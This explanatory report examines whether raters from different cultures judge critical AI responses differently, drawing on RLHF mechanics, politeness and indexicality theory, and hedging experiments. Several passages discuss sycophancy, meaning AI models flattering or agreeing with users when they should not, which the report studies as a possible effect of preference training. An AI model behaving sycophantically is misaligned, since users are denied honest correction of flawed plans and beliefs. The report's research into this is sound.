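# Cross-cultural variation in raters' judgements of criticism in AI preference data

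## How raters' judgements of criticism enter AI training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text and then go through further training that shapes how they answer people. In part of this training, a developer shows a person two or more responses to the same request, the person marks the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. Researchers call these recorded choices preference data and the people who make them raters or annotators.

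Many of the responses that raters compare are critical, meaning that they find fault with the user's work, plan or belief, or correct an error. People differ in how they like to be criticised or corrected, and some of this difference may be related to country or language. If so, the composition of the rater pool (all the raters whose judgements enter one dataset) could affect how frankly a model criticises all its users. It is hard to establish whether preferences vary in this way, because datasets seldom record raters' full reasons for their choices.

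The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: developers train a language model that can follow questions, collect preference data and fit a second model to them, and then optimise the language model against the second model's scores. AI systems now supply some of the judgements that only people used to make, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert. The method mainly affects style. In one of the book's examples, a user panics about a presentation. A blunt response tells the user to stop overthinking it and a warm one acknowledges the stress, but both recommend practice and rest.

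### From one choice to a reward

Suppose a user shares a plan for a meal-delivery business and asks for an opinion. Each box sells for 12 euros and costs 14 to cook and deliver. A rater reads two responses and picks one. Response A begins by saying that the business loses two euros on every box, so more customers will mean larger losses. Response B calls the plan energetic and well informed about the market, then says of the price, "You may want to reconsider this." Response A is an explicit refutation, which states outright that something is wrong. Response B contains indirect pushback, which signals disagreement through hedges, qualifications or suggested alternatives.

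Datasets differ in how they treat that choice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, judged by over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters judged each pair independently. They chose one of six verdicts, from "much better" to "slightly better" for either response, or declared that neither response was valid, and they justified the choice in a sentence or two of English. The researchers then averaged the three closest verdicts, discarding the pair if even those lay more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. Pairs that averaged to a tie stayed in the published data but were not used in the next stage. A single rater who disagreed with the others about the meal-delivery plan would therefore usually have no effect on the average, and a pair that sharply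 divided the raters could be discarded.

The surviving comparisons train a reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The standard way to connect rewards with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two responses, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the chance that a rater prefers A. The middle expression gives each response a weight, $e$ raised to the power of its reward, and the chance that a rater prefers A is A's share of the combined weight. Dividing top and bottom by A's weight gives the expression on the right, the logistic function of the difference between the rewards. The chance depends only on that difference, so adding ten points to both rewards does not change it. It is 50 per cent when the rewards are equal, 73 per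 cent when A's reward is one point higher, and 88 per cent when it is two points higher.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the model scores A two points above B and the rater chose A, the penalty is about 0.13. If the rater chose B, it is about 2.13, and the procedure raises B's score relative to A's. In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. No rater needs to see these new responses. In this way, a rater's choice about meal boxes can slightly affect how the language model comments on a stranger's poem.

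The formula has no term for who made the choice, so each response gets one reward, whoever judged it. If raters divide along cultural lines, the reward is a compromise that depends on how many are on each side. Disagreement of some kind is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual verdicts in two datasets and found substantive disagreement over which response was better in about 39 per cent of pairs in one and 24 per cent in the other. Careless rating explained little of it. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a request that allowed several readings. Yet standard reward models separated the two responses in contested pairs about as decisively as in pairs on which the raters agreed, even when trained on every individual verdict instead of the majority's.

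### When the gentler response wins

A rater who picks Response B may be teaching the model sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise users when it should not. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 2022 work by Ethan Perez and others, who described sycophancy as a systematic bias resulting from RLHF. People do seem to like agreement. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses about 9 per cent higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic one.

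Actual preference data show a weaker preference for validation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an automated grader to score how far each response validated the user. In HH-RLHF, for which crowdworkers played the part of users, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating response exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

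The international pool of raters may not explain the small margin in Community Alignment, because the three datasets also differ in their prompts and in what they asked raters to do. Language is an unlikely explanation, since the margin was still close to zero, at 0.7 points, when Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked only at the English-language part of the dataset. The study does not compare the raters country by country.

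Response B mentions the price, and a rater may have chosen it either because it hid the problem or because it conveyed the problem kindly. The record is identical in both cases, so a vote for Response B does not show that the rater preferred sycophancy.

### Interpretation, valuation and scale use

Two raters may agree that an adviser must warn people about serious faults but differ on how serious a fault "You may want to reconsider this" implies. One rater reads the sentence as an optional suggestion and chooses Response A, because Response B seems to give no warning. The other reads it as a polite way of telling the user that the price is wrong, and is content with Response B.

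*Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) found that British and American English speakers interpret even small words such as "quite" and "very" differently. The researchers asked 23 British and 26 American participants to read short scenes in which someone described something as, for instance, "quite difficult" or "very helpful", and to judge how strongly the speaker meant it. British readers took "quite" as more of a softener than Americans did, and "very" as more of an intensifier. When a narrator made the same statement, so that there was no listener in the scene to be polite to, the difference for "very" disappeared but the difference for "quite" remained. The researchers then fitted a model in which speakers balance being informative, kind and brief. Letting the weight on kindness differ between the two countries did not improve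 the fit. Letting literal meanings differ did improve it, as did, to a lesser extent, letting readers differ in how they weighed the effort of adding a word. The samples were small and the scenes did not involve AI, but the experiment shows that researchers can separate what people think a phrase means from how polite they think it is.

Raters may also agree on what a criticism means but differ in valuation, that is, in whether they want such frankness at all. Suppose both take "You may want to reconsider this" as a clear sign that the price is wrong. One chooses A, thinking that a person about to spend their savings deserves to be given the figures plainly, while the other chooses B, thinking that an assistant should not open with a verdict of failure. Their reasons may involve what the wording suggests about the speaker (its indexical meaning) or the threat that criticism poses to the user's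 public self-image (face).

Valuation is easy to find in what people write about chatbots. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), an experiment with different styles of chatbot feedback, participants called the direct version "rude" and "bossy", and several wanted to resist it, while many called the polite one "considerate". In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to report that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging AI more often reported that it gave the most objective advice. Some of this division surely reflects what people want from a conversation,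 although the two groups may also have perceived the same replies differently.

Scale use is a rater's habit of giving high, low, middling or extreme scores regardless of the item. Two raters might read "You may want to reconsider this" identically and both find Response A somewhat more useful, yet one marks A as "much better" and the other, who avoids strong verdicts on principle, marks it "slightly better". If they score each response separately from 1 to 5, the first might give A a 4 and B a 2, while the second gives both a 3, so the second rater's preference is recorded as a tie.

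Wang and colleagues found that raters who worked on the general, scientific and programming parts of HelpSteer3 tended to rate one response as clearly better, whereas ratings on the multilingual part clustered around "slightly better". A different company had recruited and trained the multilingual raters, and their prompts may also have been easier, so that the responses differed less in quality. The researchers offer both explanations and do not decide between them. An analyst who knew only the raters' languages might have mistaken the difference for cultural reserve. To control for differences in how participants used the rating scale, Machino and colleagues converted each participant's ratings in their experiment into distances from that participant's own average before comparing countries. A forced choice between two responses also removes most of the problem, but it does not record how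 strongly the rater felt.

How a developer should respond depends on why raters disagree. If they interpret a response differently, clearer wording may satisfy all of them, since a response can be warm and still give the loss per box. If they differ in what they value, better wording won't resolve the disagreement, and the developer has to decide whose taste should prevail or let the model vary its manner from user to user. If they use the rating scale differently, the developer should correct the scores and leave the model's manner unchanged.

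### What direct evidence would look like

A direct test would describe the same fault in several styles, keeping the facts and length constant. Raters from several cultures would choose between the versions, in the same format developers use to collect preference data. They would also say how serious they thought the fault was and whether the tone was appropriate, so that researchers could distinguish how raters interpreted the criticism from how they valued it. Language complicates the design. Using one language keeps the wording identical but limits the sample to people who speak it, while translation lets others take part but may change the hedges being studied.

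Searches of preprints up to early December 2026 found no study with all of these features, though they could have missed one in a linguistics or psychology journal. The gap may partly reflect how researchers measure sycophancy. When Batzner and colleagues reviewed these methods, none of the studies in their sample had measured how people perceive sycophantic responses.

The closest experiment appears in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026). Its researchers recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese and showed them AI responses to a student who had stated something false. Each participant saw only one type of response: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the false statement. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by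 indirect pushback had a significant effect. The experiment measured beliefs, and participants could not choose between types of response because each saw only one. The researchers also drew the statements and responses separately for each language, and the Chinese speakers had more formal education than the others, so culture is one of several possible explanations for the difference.

Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, come closer to the range of countries needed. Sixty raters, five from each of 12 countries, read short English-language scenes and judged whether the AI in them showed undesirable behaviour, such as going along with a user's delusion. On four of the 11 underlying questions, majorities in different countries gave opposite answers. On questions about delusional sycophancy, however, verdicts were lenient in every country. The researchers had adapted each scene to its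 country (one dealt with *usog*, a Philippine folk explanation of illness), so raters in different countries did not judge identical text. With five raters per country, one or two people could change a majority. The raters also did not choose between responses.

The Community Alignment dataset contains real preferences from people in several countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports that 66 per cent of the comparisons are in languages other than English and that at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers could search the dataset for critical responses and compare raters' choices by country. However, the responses were not written for this purpose, so they would differ in many ways besides how they criticise.

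*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) proposes that collectivist settings may encourage sycophancy as a sign of loyalty, while people in individualist settings are more sensitive to authenticity. Nobody seems to have run the experiment needed to test this hypothesis. The available evidence is less direct and covers how people in different cultures criticise one another, how they rate other kinds of AI responses, and how changing the raters affects a model. The preference data most relevant to commercial chatbots are largely unavailable. Professional workforces produce them under contract, and Lambert lists who these raters are among the field's open questions.

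## Why the same critical wording can carry different social meanings

Suppose the user with the meal-delivery business raises the price of a box from 12 to 15 euros and forecasts 25 per cent more revenue, forgetting that some customers will stop ordering. An adviser could reply "This is wrong" or "This might be an oversimplification". Readers might think a blunt adviser competent or cold, and a hedging adviser respectful, evasive or unsure. Linguists explain such impressions in two main ways. Theories of indexicality concern what wording suggests about the speaker, while politeness theory concerns how criticism can harm a listener's public self-image. Both grew out of research on conversation between people and long predate chatbots.

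### From wording to a kind of speaker

Wording indexes something when it points to it in context, as smoke points to fire. In *Indexing Gender* (1992), the anthropologist Elinor Ochs argued that wording usually points to a social group indirectly. It first suggests a stance, an attitude towards the listener or the subject such as certainty, doubt or warmth. Listeners then associate that stance with the sort of person they expect to take it. Ochs called the link from wording to stance direct indexicality and the link from stance to social type indirect indexicality. In Jaffe's (2009) collection *Stance*, Mary Bucholtz gives the example of softened wording. People associate a mild manner with women, and in time they hear the wording itself as feminine and no longer notice the stance that linked the two.

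An adviser who writes "This is wrong" sounds certain, and a reader may associate that unsoftened certainty with an experienced engineer or with a rude stranger. "This might be an oversimplification" sounds cautious, which one reader associates with good scholars and another with consultants who avoid committing themselves. Two raters can therefore agree on how certain the adviser sounds and still form opposite opinions of the adviser.

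Bucholtz's fieldwork at a Californian high school in 2004 and 2005 shows that speakers of the same language can understand a word very differently. A teacher who spoke the Spanish of Spain had not recognised the Mexican slang word *güey*, which originally meant "ox", until a classroom aide who spoke Mexican Spanish explained it. Both women described it to Bucholtz as a vulgar insult, and the teacher had banned it from class. Yet boys from Mexico whom Bucholtz recorded on a school trip used it 347 times in about an hour, often to greet a friend and sometimes to keep a disagreement or a boast friendly. Dialect explains why the teacher had not recognised the word, but the aide and the boys treated it very differently despite speaking the same variety of Spanish.

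Such associations can also build on one another. *Indexical order and the dialectics of sociolinguistic life* (Silverstein, 2003) describes this process as orders of indexicality, and *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) illustrates it with American words for fizzy drinks. At the first order, saying "pop" instead of "soda" is evidence that a speaker comes from the Midwest. At a higher order, people know that Midwesterners say "pop", so an actor can use the word to play one. Higher-order associations can outlast the facts behind them. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and hospitable, a style once tied to the city's immigrant working class, although many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

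Hedging probably has a similar history. Researchers qualify their claims because their colleagues challenge overstatement, so a hedge can be first-order evidence that the speaker does research. Once people notice the habit, a speaker can hedge to sound scholarly, and a reader who recognises this may find it pompous. In a later lecture, *The dialectics of indexical semiosis*, Silverstein argued that commentary about language circulating in social networks influences the social meanings that wording comes to index. For instance, someone who has read many jokes about flattering chatbots may discount any praise that precedes a correction.

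Penelope Eckert uses the term "indexical field" for the range of related meanings that a linguistic form can have. The best-known example, from *Variation and the Indexical Field* (2008), is the crisp *t* that some Americans pronounce at the end of words such as "right". Depending on who is speaking and when, listeners may hear it as careful, educated, prissy or annoyed. In later work, Eckert stresses that the field keeps changing, because each judgement of a speaker slightly changes how the listener will interpret the form next time.

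Pronouncing a *t* differently does not change the literal message, but replacing "wrong" with "might be an oversimplification" does. Linguists have since extended the approach from sounds to semantics and pragmatics, for example in *Social Meaning and Linguistic Variation* (2021). Critical wording is still harder to study than pronunciation, because a rater who prefers the hedged reply may like its manner or may think its claim is more accurate.

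### Criticism as a threat to face

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out the most influential theory of politeness in a 1978 essay, reissued as the book *Politeness* in 1987. They assumed that everyone wants to maintain face, which consists of positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face, the wish to act freely and without imposition. Criticism threatens positive face because it expresses disapproval. Criticism that includes an order, such as "This is wrong, so recalculate it", also threatens negative face.

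According to Brown and Levinson, speakers choose their wording after weighing how serious the threat is:

$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

Here $W_x$ is the weight of the threatening act $x$, $D(S,H)$ is the social distance between the speaker and the hearer, $P(H,S)$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, and $R_x$ is how much the act counts as an imposition in their culture. As the weight rises, the speaker moves from blunt wording to friendly or deferential softening, then to hints, and finally to saying nothing.

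If we score distance, power difference and imposition from 1 to 5, a close friend who questions the user's revenue forecast might score 1, 1 and 2. The total is 4, and the friend could simply say "This is wrong". If the user owns the company and the critic joined it last week, distance might be 4 and power difference 5. The total for the same remark is then 11, and the new employee would probably hedge. In a community that treats criticism of someone's finances as more serious, imposition might be 4 instead of 2, which raises both totals by two points. The numbers are invented, and the theory gives no procedure for measuring them, but the example shows how Brown and Levinson could call the mechanism universal and still expect people in different cultures to speak differently.

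Several East Asian linguists objected that the mechanism assumes a Western individual who guards a private territory. Yoshiko Matsumoto, in *Reexamination of the Universality of Face* (1988), argued that Japanese speakers are more concerned with acknowledging their place in relation to others. When they meet someone, they commonly use a formula asking that person to look after them, which is literally an imposition but is polite because it recognises dependence. Matsumoto also pointed out that a Japanese speaker must choose between plain and polite verb forms even for a statement that threatens nobody, such as "Today is Saturday". Sachiko Ide's *Formal Forms and Discernment* (1989) similarly distinguished strategic politeness from *wakimae*, or discernment, the near-automatic use of whatever form the relationship requires.

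In *Politeness Phenomena in Modern Chinese* (1990), Yueguo Gu observed that when a host presses a guest to stay for dinner, Chinese speakers would not ordinarily regard the invitation as a threat to face, even though it restricts the guest's freedom. Gu also treated politeness as a social norm that includes lowering oneself and elevating the other person. A critic who begins "my understanding is limited" may be following that norm while having no doubt about the error.

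Defenders of the theory reply that it can explain these cases. In *Universal Politeness Theory* (2004), Atsushi Fukada and Noriko Asato argued that distance and power are already high when a Japanese speaker addresses a superior, so even a harmless remark has enough weight to call for honorifics. Geoffrey Leech concluded in *Politeness: Is There an East-West Divide?* (2007) that Eastern and Western politeness differ in degree but share the same underlying constraints. Fukada and Asato's reply preserves the formula, but "threat" loses much of its ordinary meaning if telling one's manager what day it is counts as a weighty act.

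The dispute affects what a developer would need to change. If Brown and Levinson are right, raters from different cultures disagree about how threatening a criticism is, and adjusting the amount of softening should satisfy them. If Matsumoto and Ide are right, the amount of softening may not matter. In Japanese, a hedged criticism in plain form could offend a stranger, while a blunt correction with polite verb endings could be acceptable.

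### Readings of a blunt and a hedged reply

Readers could form almost any of the impressions in the opening example from either reply. The table lists conditions that might lead a reader to each impression.

| Impression of the adviser | "This is wrong" | "This might be an oversimplification" |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | The reader expects experts to give clear verdicts. | The reader expects experts to qualify their claims. |
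| Cold | The reader expects some recognition of effort first. | The reader expects a friend to speak plainly and finds the phrase formal. |
| Respectful | The reader thinks that adults deserve frankness. | The reader thinks that a critic should let people find their own mistakes. |
| Evasive | The adviser refuses to explain the verdict. | The reader suspects a serious error and wants a definite answer. |
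| Unsure | The adviser's tone sounds defensive. | The reader takes "might" literally. |

The communities people belong to can affect how they interpret criticism. Someone trained in a workshop where colleagues point out errors immediately may regard "This is wrong" as ordinary cooperation. Someone from an office where managers deliver bad news in private, after some praise, may hear anger in the same words. Such differences can arise between neighbours as well as between people in different countries.

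The situation also affects which meaning a reader takes from the wording. Even a reader who usually likes gentle criticism may find the hedge evasive if the user is about to sign a loan agreement based on the forecast. A reader who likes frankness may still find the blunt reply harsh if the user is a teenager doing a school exercise. The speaker's social position matters too. The hedge probably sounds respectful coming from the company's new employee, but the same words may sound like a disguised refusal coming from the bank's loan officer, who has no reason to defer.

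People sometimes hedge even when they know the answer, so a listener who takes a hedge as a sign of ignorance can be wrong. Ochs (1991), in *Socialization through Language and Interaction*, describes two cases from other researchers' recordings. In one, knowledgeable Japanese women presented themselves as uncertain to show deference to a male colleague who supervised them. In the other, an academic counsellor often withheld an opinion about which course a student should choose, because the institution held that counsellors should inform students and not advise them.

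### Hedges as tact or as doubt

The difference between "respectful" and "unsure" is the part of this example with good experimental evidence. In *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005) gave 112 business students in Leeds eight statements containing either "possibly" or "probably". Four were neutral, such as a forecast of a snowstorm in Scotland, and four were criticisms or impositions, such as "You have possibly made a big mistake". For each statement, the students judged how well each probability from 10 to 100 per cent matched what the speaker had in mind.

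The median student matched "possibly" to a probability of about 55 per cent in neutral statements and 74 per cent in threatening ones. For "probably", the figures were 66 and 85 per cent. The students evidently heard some of the hedging as politeness and corrected for it. However, part of the gap may arise because a speaker can be certain that you have made a mistake, whereas nobody can be certain about next week's weather. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also acknowledged that all the threatening statements began with "You" or "Your" and none of the neutral ones did.

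Their next experiment kept the speaker the same and asked about tact directly. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert analysed answers from 810 French adults who imagined their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and likewise from deafness. Insomnia and deafness were about equally common in France, and everyone in the final sample considered deafness the worse news. The participants again judged which probabilities the doctor had in mind, then said whether the doctor had used the word out of uncertainty or to break the news tactfully.

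For insomnia, 17 per cent of participants chose tact, and for deafness 60 per cent did. Those who heard tact gave much higher probabilities than those who heard doubt:

| Condition | Average best match among those who heard doubt | Average best match among those who heard tact |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 57% | 71% |
| Deafness | 55% | 74% |

Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was uncertain about both conditions, the estimates for insomnia and deafness were almost identical, at 57 and 56 per cent. So severity by itself seems to have had little effect on how people understood the word. It mattered because it made them more likely to suspect the doctor was being kind.

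The experiment does not fully establish that order of events. Participants gave their probabilities before they answered the question about tact, so some may have settled on a high figure and then explained it as kindness. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* points out that almost all earlier research looked only at listeners, so there is also little evidence about whether speakers downplay the odds in this way. Still, the results may explain why one rater in the earlier meal-delivery example took "You may want to reconsider this" as tact and the other took it as doubt.

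Neither experiment compared cultures. A cultural difference would follow if people in one community expected more tact from advisers than people in another, because they would correct more heavily for a hedge. It could also arise if one community considered a given fault more serious, as the French participants did with deafness.

### When the adviser is a machine

Every term in Brown and Levinson's formula becomes uncertain when the speaker is a chatbot. For example, it is unclear how socially distant a program is from its user, or whether the user has power over it. Face is also normally mutual. The linguist Terkourafi notes in lecture slides that speakers and addressees both need to be liked and left free to act, and that these needs arise only in interaction. Criticism between people can start an argument or end a friendship. A chatbot has no friendship to lose, though the company that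 runs it may lose a customer.

People may apply ordinary rules of politeness to conversations with a chatbot. In *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024) examined a widely read 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose internal code name was Sydney. When Roose asked for the code name, the chatbot apologised and explained that it was confidential. Politeness theory treats an apology and an explanation as standard ways to soften a refusal, and Roose later commented on how polite the chatbot had been. Roose ignored many of the chatbot's questions, and some commentators accused him of being inconsiderate towards it. Jones and colleagues analysed only the wording and made no assumptions about inner states. Because they studied a single conversation in American English, their case shows that readers can judge a chatbot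 by human manners, but not how commonly they do.

Other conversational moves fail because the speaker is a machine. Zhou and colleagues discuss an AI-generated podcast in which one host mentions old Hollywood films, "the ones your grandma might watch". Between two people, the remark would draw on personal experience and create some rapport with the listener. A language model has no grandmother, so the listener has to reinterpret the exchange as a way of introducing material the system was about to present anyway. Similarly, a human mentor can soften "This is wrong" by adding "I made the same mistake in my first year", but the same addition would be false if a chatbot made it.

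A chatbot's lack of social standing could change a rater's reading of its criticism in either direction. Some people may find blunt correction easier to accept from a program because no colleague is looking down on them, while others may find it presumptuous because the program has not earned the right to judge. Hedges are ambiguous too. A chatbot has no fear of a manager, so raters have one less reason to read "might" as deference. Many users know that chatbots make mistakes, so they may read it as real doubt. They may also attribute it to company policy, much as a student might with the counsellor Ochs describes.

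When raters judge replies to someone else's request, the criticism threatens a stranger's face, and the rater has to imagine how the stranger would feel. A rater who would personally welcome "This is wrong" may still choose a hedged version for the stranger's sake.

### National traits and stereotypes

Zhou and colleagues argue that lists of national traits, in which Germans like direct criticism and Japanese people avoid it, often record stereotypes. They examined the practice of collecting cultural facts from online discussion, usually in the form "In this group, people widely accept this belief". People who post about culture shock describe what seemed remarkable to them, so a program that gathers thousands of such posts learns how those people see a culture. It also misses whatever people do without commenting on it.

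Their other objection is that the same style can mean different things even from the same speaker. They cite Elaine Chun's research on Asian American high-school students who sometimes imitated a foreign accent. The imitation could be a way of accommodating immigrant parents, or mockery when used between classmates. A rule that assigned one meaning to the accent would be wrong in one of these situations, and the rule "hedges are respectful in Japan" has the same weakness.

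*Culture is Not Trivia* is a position paper, and its criticism applies most directly to facts gathered from talk about cultures. An experiment in which people from two countries react to the same sentence does not depend on such talk, although it can still use country too crudely as a proxy for culture. Zhou and colleagues also do not dismiss stereotypes as useless, since higher-order associations develop out of real patterns of speech and may still reflect them. Stereotypes could even influence the ratings, because a rater recruited to represent a country may choose the reply that people there are supposed to like.

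Zhou and colleagues recommend specifying the application and its audience before deciding which cultural boundaries matter. Their example is a healthcare chatbot, for which grouping users by medical literacy may be more useful than grouping them by nationality. For criticism of business plans, it might be more useful to separate people who have dealt with investors from those who have not.

### Predictions and open questions

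If social meaning depends on the situation, the gap between two groups of raters should vary from case to case. They might agree about a bug in a program but disagree sharply about a poem written for a funeral. A gap of the same size in every case would fit these theories poorly and would look more like a difference in how the groups use the rating scale. Bonnefon and Villejoubert's results suggest a second testable prediction, that more raters will take a hedge as tact as a fault becomes more serious. "Might" should therefore convey a stronger warning about the loan than about the school exercise.

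The theories do not predict which group will prefer which reply, or by how much, so they can be used to explain almost any result afterwards. If Japanese raters preferred hedged criticism, a researcher could attribute it to concern for face. If they preferred blunt criticism, the researcher could say that a machine has no social place for anyone to acknowledge. A fair test requires researchers to predict the preference in advance and, preferably, to measure separately the expectations that are supposed to produce it.

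Sociolinguists usually measure social meaning by changing one linguistic form and asking people to judge the speaker. Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, showed participants pairs of tweets such as "Not sure but nvr mind" and "Not sure but never mind". They rated how formal each tweet was and how careful its writer seemed, and guessed the writer's age. Language models given the same task produced ratings that generally correlated strongly with people's but were distributed differently. An AI judge could therefore reproduce the average impression of a wording and still misrepresent how much people disagree about it.

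The two spellings of "never" mean the same thing, so comparing them separates social meaning from literal meaning. This is harder with blunt and hedged criticisms, because "might" can express doubt. A researcher could tell participants beforehand that the adviser has checked the forecast and is certain that it is false. Participants would then have little reason to take "might" as doubt, and differences in their ratings would mostly reflect their opinion of the adviser's manner.

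## Studies of how people in different cultures give and judge criticism

A rater who compares two critical responses judges existing wording, whereas most cross-cultural research on criticism measures how people express themselves. Linguists usually record what people write or say when they have to criticize someone, and psychologists usually ask people how direct they tend to be. A person who hedges every criticism they make may still like to receive a blunt one, so neither kind of evidence shows which response that person would prefer. There is also little of this research, and Nguyen (2005), in *Criticizing and Responding to Criticism in a Foreign Language*, complained that researchers had concentrated on a small set of speech acts and neglected criticism. Studies of requests and of indirect remarks in general have to fill some of the gaps.

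### High-context and low-context communication

In *Beyond Culture* (1976), the anthropologist Edward Hall proposed the best-known explanation for cultural differences in directness. In high-context communication, listeners infer much of the message from cues other than the words, such as the speaker's rank, a shared history, a pause or a glance. In low-context communication, the words contain nearly everything the listener needs. Writers who use the scheme usually place Japan, China and Korea towards the high-context end and Germany and the United States towards the low-context end.

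Suppose a manager reads the meal-delivery forecast and, after a long silence, calls it "an interesting approach". An employee who knows how warmly this manager praises good work would hear a rejection, but a newcomer might hear a compliment. If Hall's scheme applies to raters, those from East Asia should find more criticism in "You may want to reconsider this" than Americans do, and should less often need an explicit refutation.

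Psychologists often connect the scheme with collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual. On this view, people in collectivist cultures speak indirectly because open criticism would disturb the group. Researchers compare Japan and the United States most often, but Matsumoto (2018), in *Time to rethink the common view*, endorses a review by Takano and Osaka and argues that the data do not support the picture of typically collectivist Japanese and typically individualist Americans. If Matsumoto is right, Japanese speakers might still be more indirect than Americans, but collectivism would be a poor explanation.

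Even where countries differ, an individual's outlook may be more informative than their country. Gudykunst, Ting-Toomey and colleagues found in *The Influence of Cultural Individualism-Collectivism, Self Construals, and Individual Values* that people's values and whether they saw themselves as independent or bound to others predicted their communication styles better than their culture's individualism or collectivism did. Preference datasets seldom record such information about raters.

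### What people say and write

According to House, in *Impoliteness in Germany*, German speakers tend to speak directly and explicitly, and to focus more on the content of a remark than on the person they are addressing. House illustrates this with conversations between Germans and people from other cultures, some of them from academic advising sessions, where an adviser may have to tell a student that a plan will not work. These examples cannot establish how common the style is or whether Germans like being advised this way, but they suggest that "Western" is too broad a label for a rater pool. English speakers generally soften their remarks more than Germans do, although both are on the low-context side of Hall's scheme.

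Because natural conversations are hard to compare across countries, many linguists use a discourse completion task, a questionnaire that describes situations and asks participants to write what they would say. The thesis *Criticism in English and Thai* combined this task with rating scales. Its 45 Thai and 42 American business students read, in their own language, nine situations that each involved a problem at work and a person of a particular rank. For each situation, they wrote a criticism and judged a set of ready-made responses. The two groups were similar in some ways and different in others, and the rank of the person addressed affected their choices. However, the writing task and the rating scales gave partly inconsistent results for the same situations. The thesis treats this inconsistency as a weakness, but for research on raters it is useful evidence that the criticisms people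 write don't reliably predict the ones they will choose from a list.

Written and spoken data also suggest that the stereotype of English speakers as direct and Japanese speakers as indirect is too simple. Rinnert (1995), in *Culturally Influenced Communication Patterns*, points out that speakers of both languages vary how indirectly they make requests, depending on how much they are asking and of whom. British and American teachers in Japan, including Rinnert, were taken aback when students brought them an essay and said, "I want you to correct my English," because it sounded to them like an order from a superior.

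Rinnert also discusses a 1993 finding that Japanese speakers used relatively few politeness markers when they spoke English. They may not have known the markers, or they may have believed that English speakers are direct and tried to fit in. A Japanese rater who judges English responses could similarly choose the blunt reply because directness seems normal in English.

### What people report about themselves

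The psychologist Thomas Holtgraves published a questionnaire on conversational indirectness in 1997. Participants rate their agreement with 19 statements on a seven-point scale. Some are about how a person interprets other people's remarks, such as whether they look for hidden meanings, and the rest are about how indirectly the person speaks. Students in Seoul scored higher on both than American students did, as Hall's scheme would predict.

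A more recent comparison, *Choosing One's Words* (Berrios, Hu and Vaid, 2025), gave the questionnaire to 56 native speakers of English and 32 native speakers of Korean at a university in Texas but found no overall difference between them. This was not a close replication, because the Koreans had lived in the United States for 4.4 years on average, answered in English and were about eight years older than the Americans. The team had also reported results from the same project in 2008, so the data may be much older than the article. Still, Korean raters who live abroad and work in English are fairly common, and the result is a reason not to assume that they will answer like students in Seoul. Berrios and colleagues also cite a 2004 study by Hara and Kim, who found no significant difference between Asian and European American students in Hawaii, although students who saw themselves as more bound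 to others reported more indirectness.

In *Conversing Across Cultures*, a set of four experiments from 2003, Sanchez-Burks, Lee and colleagues argued that the size of the difference depends on the setting. They traced an American belief that personal feelings have no place at work to Calvinist Protestantism, and contrasted it with East Asian cultures in which people attend to relationships at work as much as outside it. In one experiment, 35 American, 58 Korean and 59 Chinese business students answered Holtgraves's questions about either a colleague or someone they knew only outside work. The Americans reported being less indirect with colleagues than the Koreans and Chinese did, but the groups did not differ in their answers about other acquaintances.

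The next experiment repeated the comparison with 82 American and 137 East Asian students at one American university. Higher scores mean more indirectness:

| Group | With a colleague | With someone outside work |
|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 2.94 | 3.72 |
| East Asians | 3.74 | 3.61 |

Nearly all the difference between the groups came from how Americans described themselves at work. Collectivism did not explain this gap, which remained when the researchers adjusted for collectivism scores. Students who scored higher on collectivism were only slightly more indirect (a correlation of 0.13, or less than 2 per cent of the variation).

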